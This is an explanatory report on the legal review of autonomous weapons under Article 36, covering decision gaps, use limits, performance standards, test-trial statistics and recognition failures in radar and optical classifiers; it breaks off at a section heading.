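# Restricting an Autonomous Weapon After Legal Review: Limits on Use, Built-in Limits and Required Human Input

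## What a weapons review decides and when an autonomous weapon falls short

An autonomous weapon is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Its sensors measure properties such as heat, shape, speed or sound, and it fires when the readings match a target profile, the sensor pattern that the weapon treats as a target. Armed forces already use such weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), lists mines, some loitering munitions (drones that circle an area until they detect a target) and the short-range guns that shoot down missiles approaching a ship. Apart from mines, most of these weapons fire at missiles, radars or warships, in places without civilians, while an operator watches and can intervene. Militaries are now extending the use of autonomous weapons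 to more kinds of targets and places.

A weapons review is a state's legal assessment of whether a new weapon complies with international law, including the rules that govern fighting in war, known as the law of armed conflict or international humanitarian law. The reviewer may find that an autonomous weapon performs well enough in some conditions but not in others. The reviewer can then approve it with restrictions rather than reject it. These can limit how people use the weapon, require changes to the weapon itself, or require a person to make a particular decision.

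### The duty to review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires any party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". A state should never field a weapon if the law would forbid every use of it, but if the law would forbid only certain uses, the state can field the weapon and rule those uses out. The ICRC, in *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons, Means and Methods of Warfare* (2006), gives both as the aim of the article, so restricted approval is one of the results the treaty's drafters provided for.

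A weapons review has to cover only the weapon's normal or expected use, meaning the targets, surroundings and manner of use for which the state is reviewing it. The state does not have to foresee every misuse, since soldiers can misuse almost anything. But it cannot assess the hardware alone, because whether a weapon passes can depend on how it is used.

Article 36 binds the parties to the Protocol. Jevglevskaja, in *International Law and Weapons Review*, counted 174 parties at the time of writing and 22 states outside the Protocol, including the United States, Israel, India, Pakistan, Iran and Turkey. The ICRC thinks those 22 states arguably have the same duty under customary law, the unwritten rules that bind states because states generally follow them and accept them as law. It reasons that no state may use an illegal weapon, so every state has to find out whether its weapons are legal.

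Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, finds the case that customary law requires reviews less secure. Very wide participation in the treaty supports it, as does a similar duty in a declaration of 1868, but many parties probably never carry out reviews. The practice of states outside the treaty carries special weight, yet only two of them, the United States and Israel, are known to review their weapons. The United States does so as a matter of policy and has stated that it does not regard Article 36 as customary law. Israel calls reviews the best way to keep its weapons lawful but does not call them an obligation.

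Buchan prefers to derive a similar duty to review weapons from the Geneva Conventions, which oblige states to "ensure respect" for the law of armed conflict. A state can hardly do that if it fields weapons it has never checked. This duty is narrower than the one in Article 36 because it arises only before fielding and covers only the law of armed conflict.

The question is less pressing for the United States because it set up its own review mechanism before the Protocol existed. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a study by Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021) for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, notes that the country did so in 1974, three years before the Protocol. States also have their own reasons to check their weapons. Customary law binds a state to the basic rules on attacks whether or not it has signed a treaty, and the state is responsible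 for any breaches.

### Three rules for every attack

Under the rule of distinction, attackers may target only combatants and military objectives, never civilians or civilian objects. They also may not target soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. An object counts as a military objective only while it contributes effectively to military action and its destruction would bring a definite military advantage. If an army borrows a civilian truck to carry troops to the front, the truck is a lawful target during that trip. When it goes back to hauling vegetables, it is a civilian object again, even though it looks the same.

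Even when the target is lawful, proportionality forbids an attack if the attacker should expect civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Buchan discusses an Israeli system called Where's Daddy?, which tracks suspected fighters to their homes. A low-ranking fighter may be a lawful target, but killing one brings little military advantage, and a bomb on a home in a crowded district may also kill the family and the neighbours. The commander has to weigh that advantage against the expected civilian harm before ordering the strike.

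The rule of precautions in attack requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target, limit civilian harm, and call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. It applies even when the expected civilian harm would not be excessive. For example, if a commander can achieve the same military gain by striking a building a few hours later, when fewer civilians will be nearby, the commander should wait.

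### What the traditional review leaves to the soldier

No treaty prescribes a method for weapons reviews. State practice nevertheless follows a broad pattern, which Damian Copeland, an Australian military lawyer, sets out in the Lieber Institute's *AWS Legal Review Series* (2024):

1. The reviewer establishes whether the item is a weapon, or a means or method of warfare, that needs a review at all.
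2. The reviewer looks for a specific prohibition or restriction that binds the state, such as the bans on poison, chemical weapons and blinding lasers.
3. If there is none, the reviewer applies the general prohibitions: on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, and on weapons that are indiscriminate by nature because nobody can direct them at a specific military objective or limit their effects as the law requires.
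4. The reviewer adds any national policy that goes further than the law.

This sequence does not normally include distinction, proportionality or precautions. Lawyers distinguish weapons law, which concerns whether a weapon is unlawful in itself, from targeting law, which concerns how people use a lawful one. The traditional review covers weapons law and leaves targeting law to commanders and users.

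Whether an attack is lawful can depend on what the soldier knows at the time, which a lawyer reviewing the weapon years earlier cannot know. Buchan gives the example of a soldier who hears rustling and fires her rifle blindly into dense woodland. She has probably carried out an indiscriminate attack. But if she is crossing enemy territory and intelligence reports have warned of an ambush from that wood, she probably has not. The reviewer therefore presumes a human operator who will obey the law, and relies on military discipline and the courts to deal with one who does not.

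Even so, the separation was never complete. The ICRC's 2006 guide gives the example of a weapon with a very wide blast, which soldiers could hardly use lawfully against a target among civilians. The ICRC advises the reviewer to approve such a weapon with conditions, and to have them written into the rules of engagement or operating procedures. Conditional approval is therefore older than the debate on autonomy, though in that example a person still chooses each target.

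### The same machine gun without the soldier

Sanders and Copeland, in *Developing an approach to the legal review of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, review a heavy machine gun twice to show what autonomy changes. When a soldier fires it, the reviewer only needs to work through the four steps. The gunner and the chain of command are responsible for sparing an enemy with raised hands and for making sure that people by the treeline are not farmers.

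The same gun could instead be mounted on a system that defends itself, with no person choosing when or at whom it fires. The barrel and ammunition are unchanged, so the reviewer will find nothing new under the specific or general prohibitions on weapons. But the first review assumed a law-abiding operator, and this system has none. Sanders and Copeland conclude that the reviewer must now assess in detail the rules that the first review could skip, including those on telling civilians from combatants, sparing people who are out of the fight and taking precautions.

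The person who switches on an autonomous weapon can exercise some of the judgement that the gunner used to exercise. The ICRC's 2026 paper insists that the legal duties stay with human beings, who must judge before activation whether every strike the weapon might make would be lawful, across the whole area and time in which it is active. But whether anyone can make that judgement depends heavily on decisions that engineers made long before. Boulanin and colleagues argue for a wider review mainly because part of the legal assessment is already fixed in the weapon's design.

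Take recognition software that confuses army trucks with civilian ones. The commander cannot correct the confusion at the moment of firing, because the commander has no part in that moment. The most the commander can do is keep the weapon away from roads that civilians use, and for that someone has to have told the commander about the fault. The review is the obvious place to find it, since that is where test results and legal rules come together. (Copeland would add a separate "functional review" step for the purpose.)

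### Whether a review must cover targeting law

States disagree about whether a weapons review must consider the targeting rules. Boulanin and colleagues cite the Netherlands for the view that it must. On this view, if the reviewer is not satisfied that the state can use the weapon in line with those rules, the state should keep it out of service or at least place limits on it. They cite the United States for the opposing view that the targeting rules do not necessarily determine whether a weapon is lawful. On that view, most weapons have both lawful and unlawful uses, the user is responsible for choosing between them, and reviewers assume that forces will use approved weapons in accordance with the law.

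Boulanin and colleagues call the strict separation of weapons law from targeting law "questionable" for autonomous weapons and recommend including the targeting rules in the review, which seems right. The American argument for separation has some force, since a weapon that misreads trucks is not illegal in the way that poison gas is, and on an empty stretch of sea the fault may never matter. But Article 36 covers any prohibition in the Protocol, including the targeting rules, and the ICRC's guide accordingly lists proportionality among the rules for a reviewer to consider. Article 36 binds only parties to the Protocol, and the United States is not one, so the better argument against its position is practical. Assuming that the user will obey the law is little help when the user cannot see, and did not choose, what the weapon will hit.

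The two views may differ less in practice than in theory. Under either view, someone has to learn where the weapon fails before a commander can use it lawfully. The narrower view leaves open whether a bad finding can prevent approval or only becomes advice to the user.

Another disagreement concerns who may apply the law. A reviewer who accepts that a machine may carry out a legal rule measures how well the weapon distinguishes, while one who thinks only people may do so looks at how far the weapon's features help or hinder the person who activates it. The ICRC firmly holds the second view and objects to saying that weapons make decisions, arguing that a human being always makes the decision to attack. A weapon's "decision" is best understood as shorthand for a sorting of sensor data that people choose to rely on.

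### Three outcomes and the decision gap

According to Sanders and Copeland, a review of a conventional weapon generally ends with a recommendation that the weapon is lawful, lawful with restrictions on its use, or unlawful. Practitioners have told Boulanin and colleagues that the second result, which some call a "yellow-lighted" review, is becoming more common, notably for autonomous weapons.

Buchan illustrates this with an uncrewed vehicle that carries a machine gun and selects its own targets. In tests, it distinguishes combatants from civilians accurately when driving slowly over stable ground in good weather, but far less accurately at high speed, on rough ground and in bad weather. A reviewer would be wrong to find the weapon lawful without conditions, or to find it unlawful.

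This vehicle has a decision gap, which is a decision that the law requires but the weapon cannot make to the required standard in some or all conditions. The required standard is the level of performance that the reviewing state demands of a function governed by the law. The reviewer can address the gap with three kinds of restriction.

- A use limit is a restriction that people must obey on where, when, how or against what they use the weapon, for instance an order to deploy the vehicle only in good weather and on firm ground.
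- A built-in limit is a restriction that the weapon's own software or hardware enforces whatever the user wants, for instance a lock that keeps the gun from firing above a certain speed.
- Required human input is a condition that the weapon may not attack until a person has made a specified decision, for instance that the figure in the sights is a combatant.

All three have some support in the legal literature. Buchan would give commanders a checklist of the conditions in which the vehicle performs well enough, and quotes the lawyer Marco Sassòli on "construction changes that make certain uses impossible". Sanders and Copeland mention programming the weapon to require human input for a decision it cannot lawfully make itself. If no such measure is technically possible, or if those available are inadequate, the reviewer may have to conclude, as Buchan says, that the state cannot field the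 weapon.

### Weapons that no restriction can rescue

A decision gap is different from a prohibition on the weapon itself. For example, because the law forbids poison, an autonomous sprayer of poison gas would be unlawful even if it distinguished soldiers from civilians perfectly and a human operator confirmed every target.

Other prohibitions depend on the target. Buchan points out that the rule against unnecessary suffering protects people, not equipment. A reviewer can therefore approve an autonomous incendiary weapon for use against unoccupied structures and vehicles, and forbid its use against personnel. More generally, a weapon that would breach one of the general prohibitions in some uses can still be approved if the reviewer can define a realistic use in which it complies with the law.

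The hard cases are weapons whose behaviour nobody can predict. The ICRC argues that if users cannot understand, predict or explain what a weapon will do, activating it amounts to firing blind, and the weapon is indiscriminate by nature. It is particularly concerned with weapons whose machine learning keeps changing how they work after activation. Tests of Buchan's vehicle showed where its accuracy fell off, so the reviewer could restrict its use accordingly, but an unpredictable weapon gives the reviewer no such basis for a restriction. Even good test scores do not fully establish that a weapon is lawful, because, as Buchan warns, if no one can explain why a system distinguishes well, its compliance may be "more luck than judgement".

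The number of weapons in this class is disputed. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* treats the class as a real one and calls for a treaty to ban it. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) instead argues that distinction limits when, where and how armed forces may use autonomous weapons but cannot justify a blanket ban on those that exist now or will soon. The two positions are compatible for a weapon like Buchan's vehicle, whose failures are known, so a restriction can target them. They conflict over a weapon that performs well in every test for reasons its engineers cannot explain.

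## Setting the required standard and testing the weapon against it

Buchan's example lists the armed vehicle's faults, but someone has to discover the faults of a real weapon. The law of armed conflict gives no figure for how much inaccuracy is too much, so each reviewing state has to set its own required standard and then find out whether the weapon meets it under each condition.

### The functional review

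Damian Copeland's proposal for this work is the functional review, the step that he would add to the four traditional ones. In the Lieber Institute's *A Functional Approach* (2024), he limits it to functions that the targeting rules govern, such as selecting a target, and suggests eight elements:

1. Identify the rules of the law of armed conflict that govern the function.
2. Identify the standard of compliance that the function must meet.
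3. Identify the operational context in which the weapon will perform it.
4. Obtain technical, functional and performance data.
5. Analyse the legal risk of the function in each intended context.
6. Determine how much human control the weapon needs for its use to be lawful.
7. Confirm which people are responsible.
8. Identify any problems of reliability, predictability or explainability that add legal risk.

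A reviewer would be wise to set the standard before looking at the performance data, as in this list, because anyone who has already seen the weapon score 91 per cent will find it easy to believe that 90 per cent is enough.

Copeland proposes testing each function in realistic scenarios that vary the terrain, weather and tactical situation, because a weapon may perform a function lawfully in one situation but not in another. The Australian Defence Force has added the functional review to its internal guide, and in March 2024 it planned to trial the step over one to two years. Copeland has since published a book on the method, *A Functional Approach to the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025).

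*Implementing Article 36 Weapon Reviews in the Light of Increasing Autonomy* (Boulanin, 2015) says that tests should cover target recognition, how often the weapon breaks down, whether trained operators can understand and override it, and whether anyone can foresee the consequences of a malfunction or a cyberattack. Testers have to examine the sensors and the software separately and then the assembled weapon. If the weapon relies on satellites or ground radar, they may also have to test what happens when those fail.

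### A table of rules against conditions

Sanders and Copeland suggest tracking the results in a table that sets each legal rule against the conditions in which the weapon may have to apply it. One row might cover the ability to tell a civilian object from a particular military objective. The entries would record the sensor data the weapon needs to make that distinction, and how well it does so in different light, at different distances, through smoke, and in open country or a city.

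Their example is a drone that can distinguish a military objective to the required standard from 300 metres. When smoke or cloud obscures the object, the drone meets the same standard only from 30 metres. Its part of the table would look like this:

| Distance to the object | Clear air | Smoke or cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 metres | Meets the standard | Meets the standard |
| 30 to 300 metres | Meets the standard | Decision gap |
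| Over 300 metres | Decision gap | Decision gap |

The drone can cope with smoke or with a distance of 200 metres, but it has trouble with the two together. A single overall score would hide this. If nine trials in ten took place in clear air, the drone could fail every trial through smoke and still score 90 per cent.

Engineers can use the table too. Sanders and Copeland mention a proposal to check the code first, then run simulations and then physical trials, to find gaps while the designers can still close them. The state can restrict or prohibit the weapon's use for tasks where it still falls short of the standard.

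### How sure an attacker must be

Every cell in the table depends on the required standard. In *New capabilities in warfare*, an article on the law and engineering of weapons reviews, Backstrom and Henderson (2013) compare three existing standards for people.

The "reasonable belief" standard comes from the trial of Stanislav Galić, who commanded the Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo. In 2003 the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) held that nobody may attack an object normally used for civilian purposes "when it is not reasonable to believe", given the attacker's circumstances and information, that the object is contributing effectively to military action. When a victim's status was in doubt, the prosecution had to show that a reasonable person could not have believed the victim to be a combatant. But the tribunal was deciding when to convict someone of a crime,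 and in a criminal trial the accused gets the benefit of the doubt. That reason for leniency does not apply when a state is deciding whether to buy ten thousand copies of a weapon.

At least two states use "reasonable certainty" in their rules of engagement, the orders that set out when forces may fire. Backstrom and Henderson cite an American rules-of-engagement card and Philippine practice. Certainty sounds stricter than belief, but neither phrase is tied to a measurable level of confidence.

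The sample rules in the *Rules of Engagement Handbook* (2009), from the International Institute of Humanitarian Law in San Remo, instead require identification by particular visual or technical means. A reviewer can easily check whether a weapon has used the prescribed camera as well as its radar, but this check does not establish how often both are wrong.

### Turning the standard into a number

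An engineer cannot design a weapon to hold a reasonable belief, so someone will eventually propose a figure such as 95 per cent. That figure may be the score that recognition software gives to one object, which is roughly how closely the sensor readings match the target profile. It may also be the share of objects that the software identified correctly in a test, or the testers' statistical confidence in their result. These can differ widely. For example, software can report a 95 per cent match for objects that it identifies correctly only 70 per cent of the time.

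Even a clearly defined figure needs a margin of error. Backstrom and Henderson consider 95 per cent confidence with a measurement uncertainty of 1 percentage point, and then of 10. The true value lies between about 94 and 96 per cent in the first case, but could be as low as 85 in the second. A state that requires 90 per cent could accept the weapon in the first case, but in the second it would not know whether the weapon passes. The state therefore has to specify in the standard how much uncertainty is acceptable. A simple way is to require the bottom of the range, rather than the middle, to reach 90 per cent.

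A success rate measures only results, so it cannot show whether a belief rests on good grounds, as a reasonable belief must. *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021) gives the example of a combatant who sees Médecins Sans Frontières helping someone and correctly concludes that the person is a civilian. The combatant is right only by luck, because the medical charity also treats wounded fighters.

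Recognition software can also give correct answers for poor reasons. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, trained a neural network on MSTAR, a public set of radar images of ten military vehicles that researchers have used as a benchmark for more than 25 years. The network identified 99 per cent of the test images correctly. Shaya then blanked out the middle of every image, where the vehicle was, and trained the network again. With only the ground around the edge to go on, it still identified 73 per cent correctly, compared with the 10 per cent expected from guessing.

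A reviewer who sees only the 99 per cent score cannot tell how much of it depends on the vehicle. Shaya recommends also publishing a score for the background alone and a score for the vehicle alone. These require two extra training runs for each test setting, and there seems to be no good reason for a weapons review to omit them.

### Whether a machine must do better than a soldier

The obvious standard for a machine is how well a trained person does the same job. International Weapons Review, a specialist group, proposed in 2017 that a machine should perform at least as well as a trained operator, and better where possible. Sanders and Copeland think a state may demand more than reasonable belief for ethical and policy reasons. The lawyers Farrant and Ford, also in 2017, would base the threshold on how a failure would affect compliance with the rule in question. Boulanin doubts that any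 general figure is possible, because whether it is enough to recognise a lawful target 80 per cent of the time depends on the target, the weapon's effects and the place.

It seems right to require that the weapon distinguish civilians from combatants at least as well as the soldiers it replaces. If it mistakes civilians for combatants more often than they do, the state has chosen a way of attacking that is more dangerous for civilians when a safer one was available. That is difficult to reconcile with the duty to take feasible precautions.

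It is less clear whether the state must require more. One reason to do so is that a soldier's mistake is usually that soldier's own, whereas a software fault is present in every copy of the weapon, so all of them may misidentify the same kind of truck. Nor can a machine's mistakes be excused by fear for its life. But if a state rejects a weapon because it is only somewhat better than its soldiers, the soldiers will continue to make more mistakes than the weapon would have, and civilians will be harmed as a result.

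The comparison between the weapon and human soldiers must be fair. A soldier who cannot see through smoke will often wait, and a test that requires an answer for every image will count that caution as an error. The state also needs to test its own operators under the same conditions as the weapon.

### Missed targets, false engagements and rare targets

Recognition software typically gives each object a score, and the weapon nominates the object (identifies it as a target) if the score reaches a threshold that the engineers choose. If they raise the threshold, the weapon nominates fewer civilian vehicles but misses more military ones.

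Missing a tank is a military problem, sometimes a serious one. But a false engagement, which is an attack on a person or object that the weapon wrongly identified as a lawful target, may kill a family in a car. A single standard for "accuracy" combines the two errors, so the state should set a separate figure for each. The weapon's sensitivity, *s*, is the share of real targets that it nominates, and its false-positive rate, *q*, is the share of non-targets that it nominates.

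The reviewer also needs to know how common targets are. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) sets out the formula for systems that flag people, and it works equally well for vehicles. If π is the proportion of vehicles that are real targets, the chance that a nominated vehicle really is one is

$$\Pr(\text{target} \mid \text{nomination}) = \frac{s\pi}{s\pi + q(1-\pi)}$$

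The top of the fraction counts the correct nominations, and the bottom counts all nominations. Suppose that a weapon nominates 95 per cent of military vehicles and wrongly nominates 5 per cent of civilian ones. For every 1,000 vehicles that pass, the formula gives these averages:

| Military vehicles per 1,000 | Correct nominations | False nominations | Share of nominations that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
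| 500 | 475 | 25 | 95% |
| 100 | 95 | 45 | 68% |
| 10 | 9.5 | 49.5 | 16% |

The weapon is the same in every row. On a road where one vehicle in a hundred is military, about five out of six nominations are wrong because there are so many civilian vehicles to misidentify. To make 95 per cent of nominations correct on that road at the same sensitivity, the engineers would have to cut the false-positive rate from one civilian vehicle in 20 to about one in 2,000. They could raise the threshold, but the weapon would then miss more real targets, which would cancel part of the gain.

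Test results can conceal this. Testers may well use similar numbers of military and civilian vehicles, which is a sensible way to measure *s* and *q*, and they will see that 95 per cent of the nominations were right. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) uses the term "label shift" for this kind of change, in which the mix of vehicles is different but the vehicles look the same. The reviewer therefore needs an estimate of the mix of traffic where the weapon will operate, and has to remember that the mix can change overnight, for example when a curfew ends.

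Some false engagements result from mistakes made before the weapon's sensors detect anything. *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025) examines software that helps people find targets and considers the risk of false positives at three stages: legal qualification, classification, and identification or location. If the people who write a target profile wrongly treat ordinary police cars as military vehicles, every attack on a police car will be a mistake even if the weapon recognises such cars perfectly, yet a recognition test would count those attacks as successes.

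### How many trials a claim needs

Suppose that a weapon gets every trial right. How much this proves depends on the number of trials, and the reasoning is short.

Let *R* be the reliability that the state wants to establish, meaning the chance of success in any one trial. If the weapon's true reliability were exactly *R*, the chance of succeeding in *n* independent trials in a row would be *R* multiplied by itself *n* times, or *Rⁿ*. If the weapon were worse than that, the chance would be lower still. The testers want this chance to be no more than 5 per cent, so that an inadequate weapon would rarely pass by luck. They therefore need *Rⁿ* ≤ 0.05, and taking logarithms gives

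$$n \geq \frac{\ln(0.05)}{\ln(R)}$$

with *n* rounded up to a whole number. A clean run of that length supports the claim of reliability *R* at 95 per cent confidence. One failure does not make the claim impossible, but the testers then have to plan for a longer series:

| Reliability to establish | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed if one failure is allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
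| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

Testers need about ten times as many trials to show that a weapon fails a tenth as often. On the road where one vehicle in a hundred is military, the weapon would be allowed to wrongly nominate at most one civilian vehicle in 2,000. To show that it meets this limit, the testers would have to present it with about 6,000 civilian vehicles and get no false nominations.

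These numbers apply to one set of conditions. Five distances, four kinds of weather and three kinds of terrain make 60 combinations, and running 299 trials for each would take 17,940 trials. Boulanin calls cost perhaps the most fundamental obstacle to testing, and suggests that states use simulations or have the manufacturer run trials to an agreed standard. Simulations also need checking, because simulated radar images still differ from measured ones, as Shaya points out.

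The trials must also be independent, and dependent trials are easy to mistake for independent ones. A camera that films one truck for ten seconds may produce 299 pictures, but these are much closer to one trial than to 299. Shaya refused to split the radar images randomly between training and testing because pictures of the same vehicle from neighbouring angles are almost duplicates.

### When the trials do not resemble the battlefield

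The formula also requires trials to be run in the conditions in which the weapon will fight, and weapons tests break this condition more often. A test without failures in a French field in June is weak evidence of how the weapon will perform in a Ukrainian town in January. Backstrom and Henderson cite a 2008 report in which advisers to the US Department of Defense found that target-recognition systems had worked in the laboratory but had not proved reliable with real data.

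Newer software has the same weakness. Shaya also used ATRNet-STAR, a larger set of radar images of 40 types of civilian vehicle in several settings. A network trained on the two simplest settings, sandstone and bare soil, identified 96.8 per cent of vehicles correctly there, but only 22.8 per cent in three unfamiliar settings (a factory, a city and woodland). When Shaya blanked out the background in training and testing, the score in the unfamiliar settings rose to 30.8 per cent, so the background that had helped the network in familiar settings was causing errors in new ones. A model that other researchers had already trained on about 180,000 radar images did not solve the problem. When the vehicle was removed from images of familiar settings, this model still identified its type correctly more often than the ordinary network did.

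Accuracy also depended on the angle from which the radar looked down. With a fixed amount of training data, average accuracy was 57 per cent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39 per cent at 30 degrees and 26 per cent at 45. Shaya then gave the network training pictures of most vehicles at the test angle but left some vehicles out. When the nearest training pictures of the omitted vehicles were 45 degrees away, the network identified 9 per cent of their images correctly and mislabelled almost 90 per cent as vehicles it had been trained on at the test angle. The network could not answer "unknown", so its answers gave an operator no sign that training pictures were missing.

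The size of the fall should worry a reviewer, because it could not have been predicted from the 96.8 per cent figure. These percentages are not rates of false engagement, however, since mistaking one model of van for another breaks no law, and choosing among 40 types is harder than telling a tank from a bus.

Optical cameras show a similar pattern. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026) tested one classifier on images of military vehicles from three videos filmed in Ukraine, and it scored 81, 88 and 45 per cent. The classifier was a general-purpose model without special military training, and there were only 289 images, so the results are weak evidence of how well a fielded weapon would perform. But a tester who had only the two easier videos would have reported a score above 80 per cent in good faith.

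Alblas and colleagues point out that testers always work from a sample because the number of possible images is practically unlimited. They used a second AI model to sort the test images by surroundings and describe each group, hoping to speed up the search for conditions that cause errors. On military images the descriptions overlapped, and the researchers do not think the method can replace human inspection yet. If it improves, it could help a reviewer decide which columns to include in the table of conditions.

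The test's definition of success also matters. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested publicly available detectors on new military footage from France and Norway. It scored them by average precision, which combines how many objects a detector finds with how many of its detections are right. The best reached 29 out of 100, and on a stricter version of the measure none exceeded 10 for small objects seen from the air. Part of the low score is an artefact, because detectors sometimes lost marks for leaving a tank's gun barrel outside the box they drew around it. More importantly for a lawyer, the test put tanks and family cars in a single "vehicle" class, so even a perfect score would not have shown that a detector could tell them apart.

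Some cases are never tested. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* notes that developers may lack examples of a class because they are too rare, expensive or dangerous to collect. Examples of soldiers surrendering under fire are presumably all three. An April 2026 Just Security article argues that the emblems and logos that mark aid workers also appear to be missing from military training data, and that testers therefore do not check whether systems recognise them. Aid workers often travel in convoys and armoured vehicles, so software may well mistake them for soldiers. A reviewer can at least add a row to the table for each protected emblem.

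The enemy will change the conditions on purpose. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge* describes a symposium exercise in which the enemy put tyres on its tanks and the sensors stopped recognising the tanks as military objectives. That trick makes the weapon overlook targets, but one that made civilian vehicles look military would make it attack them by mistake.

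A weapon's own confidence scores may not fall when its accuracy does. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) finds that a common way of estimating radar detectors' performance from such outputs tends to overstate it when conditions change, and proposes a correction. It is safer to collect new examples from the place of use and have people label them. That takes time, and Human Rights Watch (2026) warns that armed forces are adopting AI faster than they are testing it.

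The reviewer should claim a figure only for conditions that the trials covered, and should treat an empty cell in the table as a decision gap until someone fills it.

### Why proportionality resists a number

All these calculations assume that each trial has a right answer. For example, if the weapon identifies a vehicle as an army truck, someone can inspect the vehicle to check whether it is one.

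Even for distinction, testing works only up to a point. A tester can measure how well the weapon recognises a model of truck, but a truck's legal status depends on what people are using it for, as with the truck that the army borrowed. Still, the tester usually knows how the truck is being used too, having set up the scenario.

Proportionality is different because it compares military advantage with civilian harm, which have no common unit. Backstrom and Henderson observe that the result is partly subjective and likely to differ from one person to another, and describe this part of the law as "part art and not just pure science". A state could ask a panel of experienced commanders to judge a hundred invented attacks and score the weapon by how often its decisions matched theirs. The score would be useful for attacks on which the whole panel agreed, but of very little use where the commanders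 were evenly divided, and those are the attacks on which the weapon would most need testing.

Boulanin wrote in 2015 that no existing weapon understood its surroundings well enough to weigh military advantage against civilian harm, and that it was debatable whether one ever could. The legal scholar Markus Wagner, whom Backstrom and Henderson cite as holding the opposite view to theirs, concluded in 2011 that autonomous systems would never be able to comply with the rule. AI has advanced enormously since then, and predictions about what software can never do have often been wrong. A better model may give more persuasive answers, but the testing problem will remain because the reviewer will have no agreed set of correct answers to compare them with.

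Human commanders also have no set of correct answers to check their judgements against, but the law lets them make the decision because they can explain their reasons and answer for them afterwards. Someone who thinks that a machine may apply the law could accept one whose judgements were indistinguishable from those of reasonable commanders. The ICRC could not accept such a machine however well it scored in testing, because it holds that legal duties belong to people.

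A reviewer can still measure much of what goes into the judgement, including how accurately the weapon counts people near a target, how far its blast reaches and how often it hits its aim point. The state can set a required standard for each of these and leave the weighing to a person. Or it can confine the weapon to places where the attacker expects no civilian harm and so has nothing to weigh.

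## Limiting where, when and against what the weapon may be used

An order to use a weapon only where there are no civilians is a use limit. It does not change the weapon, which would still fire in a market square. The limit works only if the people who plan the mission and activate the weapon know about the order, can tell whether its conditions are met, and obey it.

A use limit can nevertheless prevent more false nominations than years of work on the software. The expected number of false nominations is the number of civilian vehicles the weapon encounters multiplied by its false-positive rate. If the rate is again 5 per cent, the weapon would wrongly nominate about 50 vehicles a day on a road that 1,000 civilian vehicles use daily. In a stretch of desert that one civilian vehicle enters each week, it would wrongly nominate about one every 20 weeks.

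Anderson, Reisner and Waxman (2014), in *Adapting the Law of Armed Conflict to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, argue that the same weapon can be lawful in one place and unlawful in another. Their examples of easy settings include tank warfare in uninhabited desert and air combat over the open ocean, where there is unlikely to be any civilian harm to weigh against the military advantage. They expect both distinction and proportionality to be very hard for an autonomous weapon in a city.

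### What each limit makes easier and what it costs

| What the limit restricts | Legal decision that it makes easier | Capability that it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Target type | Whether an object is a military objective | Attacks on other lawful targets, such as trucks carrying troops |
| Area | Distinction and proportionality, because the commander has fewer people and objects to assess | Range, and pursuit of targets that leave the area |
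| Duration | Whether the facts at activation will still hold at the moment of the strike | Waiting for targets that hide |
| Number of attacks | Proportionality, because there is a ceiling on the total harm | Fighting many targets at once |
| Weather and visibility | Distinction, because the sensors work as they did in trials | Use in fog or smoke, or at night |
| Expected presence of civilians | Distinction and proportionality | Most fighting in towns |
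| Exclusion or warning of civilians | Precautions, and proportionality if the civilians leave | Surprise, and the troops who guard the barriers |

Area and duration work together. Article 36, a British campaign group named after the treaty article, told a UN meeting in 2015 that users have less control over a weapon that operates for longer or over a wider area. Article 36 argued that an attack must be contained enough for a commander to gather and assess the facts about it. To see the effect of time, suppose that a civilian vehicle enters the area every 20 hours on average. If vehicles arrive independently and at a steady rate, the chance that at least one enters within *t* hours is

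$$1 - e^{-t/20}$$

This is 5 per cent for one hour, 14 per cent for three hours and 36 per cent for nine. Real traffic is less regular, and last week's rate is a poor guide once people start to flee.

A cap on the number of attacks also limits how many wrong attacks a software fault can cause. If the weapon mistakes one model of bus for a troop carrier, a cap of two means it can hit at most two buses. But many loitering munitions destroy themselves when they strike, so a cap of one attack per weapon adds no restriction. If a commander launches fifty of them, the cap has to apply to all fifty together.

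The ICRC accepts that a commander may consider what each strike on a radar contributes to a larger attack on one air-defence system. If the strikes are not part of a larger attack, the military advantage of each one must justify the civilian harm it causes.

To keep civilians away from the weapon, armed forces can declare exclusion zones at sea and in the air, and use barriers, signs and voice warnings on land. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) describes these measures and stresses that they do not release the user from the duty to apply the law. For example, a fisherman who enters an exclusion zone without having heard the warning is still a civilian. A reviewer also cannot assume that the sea and the sky are free of civilians. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a commercial aircraft, over the Persian Gulf.

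Lawyers who disagree about the role of people can still agree on such limits. Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, argues that the rules on precautions require a particular analysis but do not require a human to do it, so a weapon might one day do it as well or better. The ICRC rejects this. Boulanin and colleagues found that people on both sides expect users to control the weapon's targets, its area and time of operation, and its surroundings. They differ over how long the limits should last. Improvements in the weapon would justify relaxing limits that only make up for weak technology, but not limits that protect human judgement.

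### Objects that are military by nature

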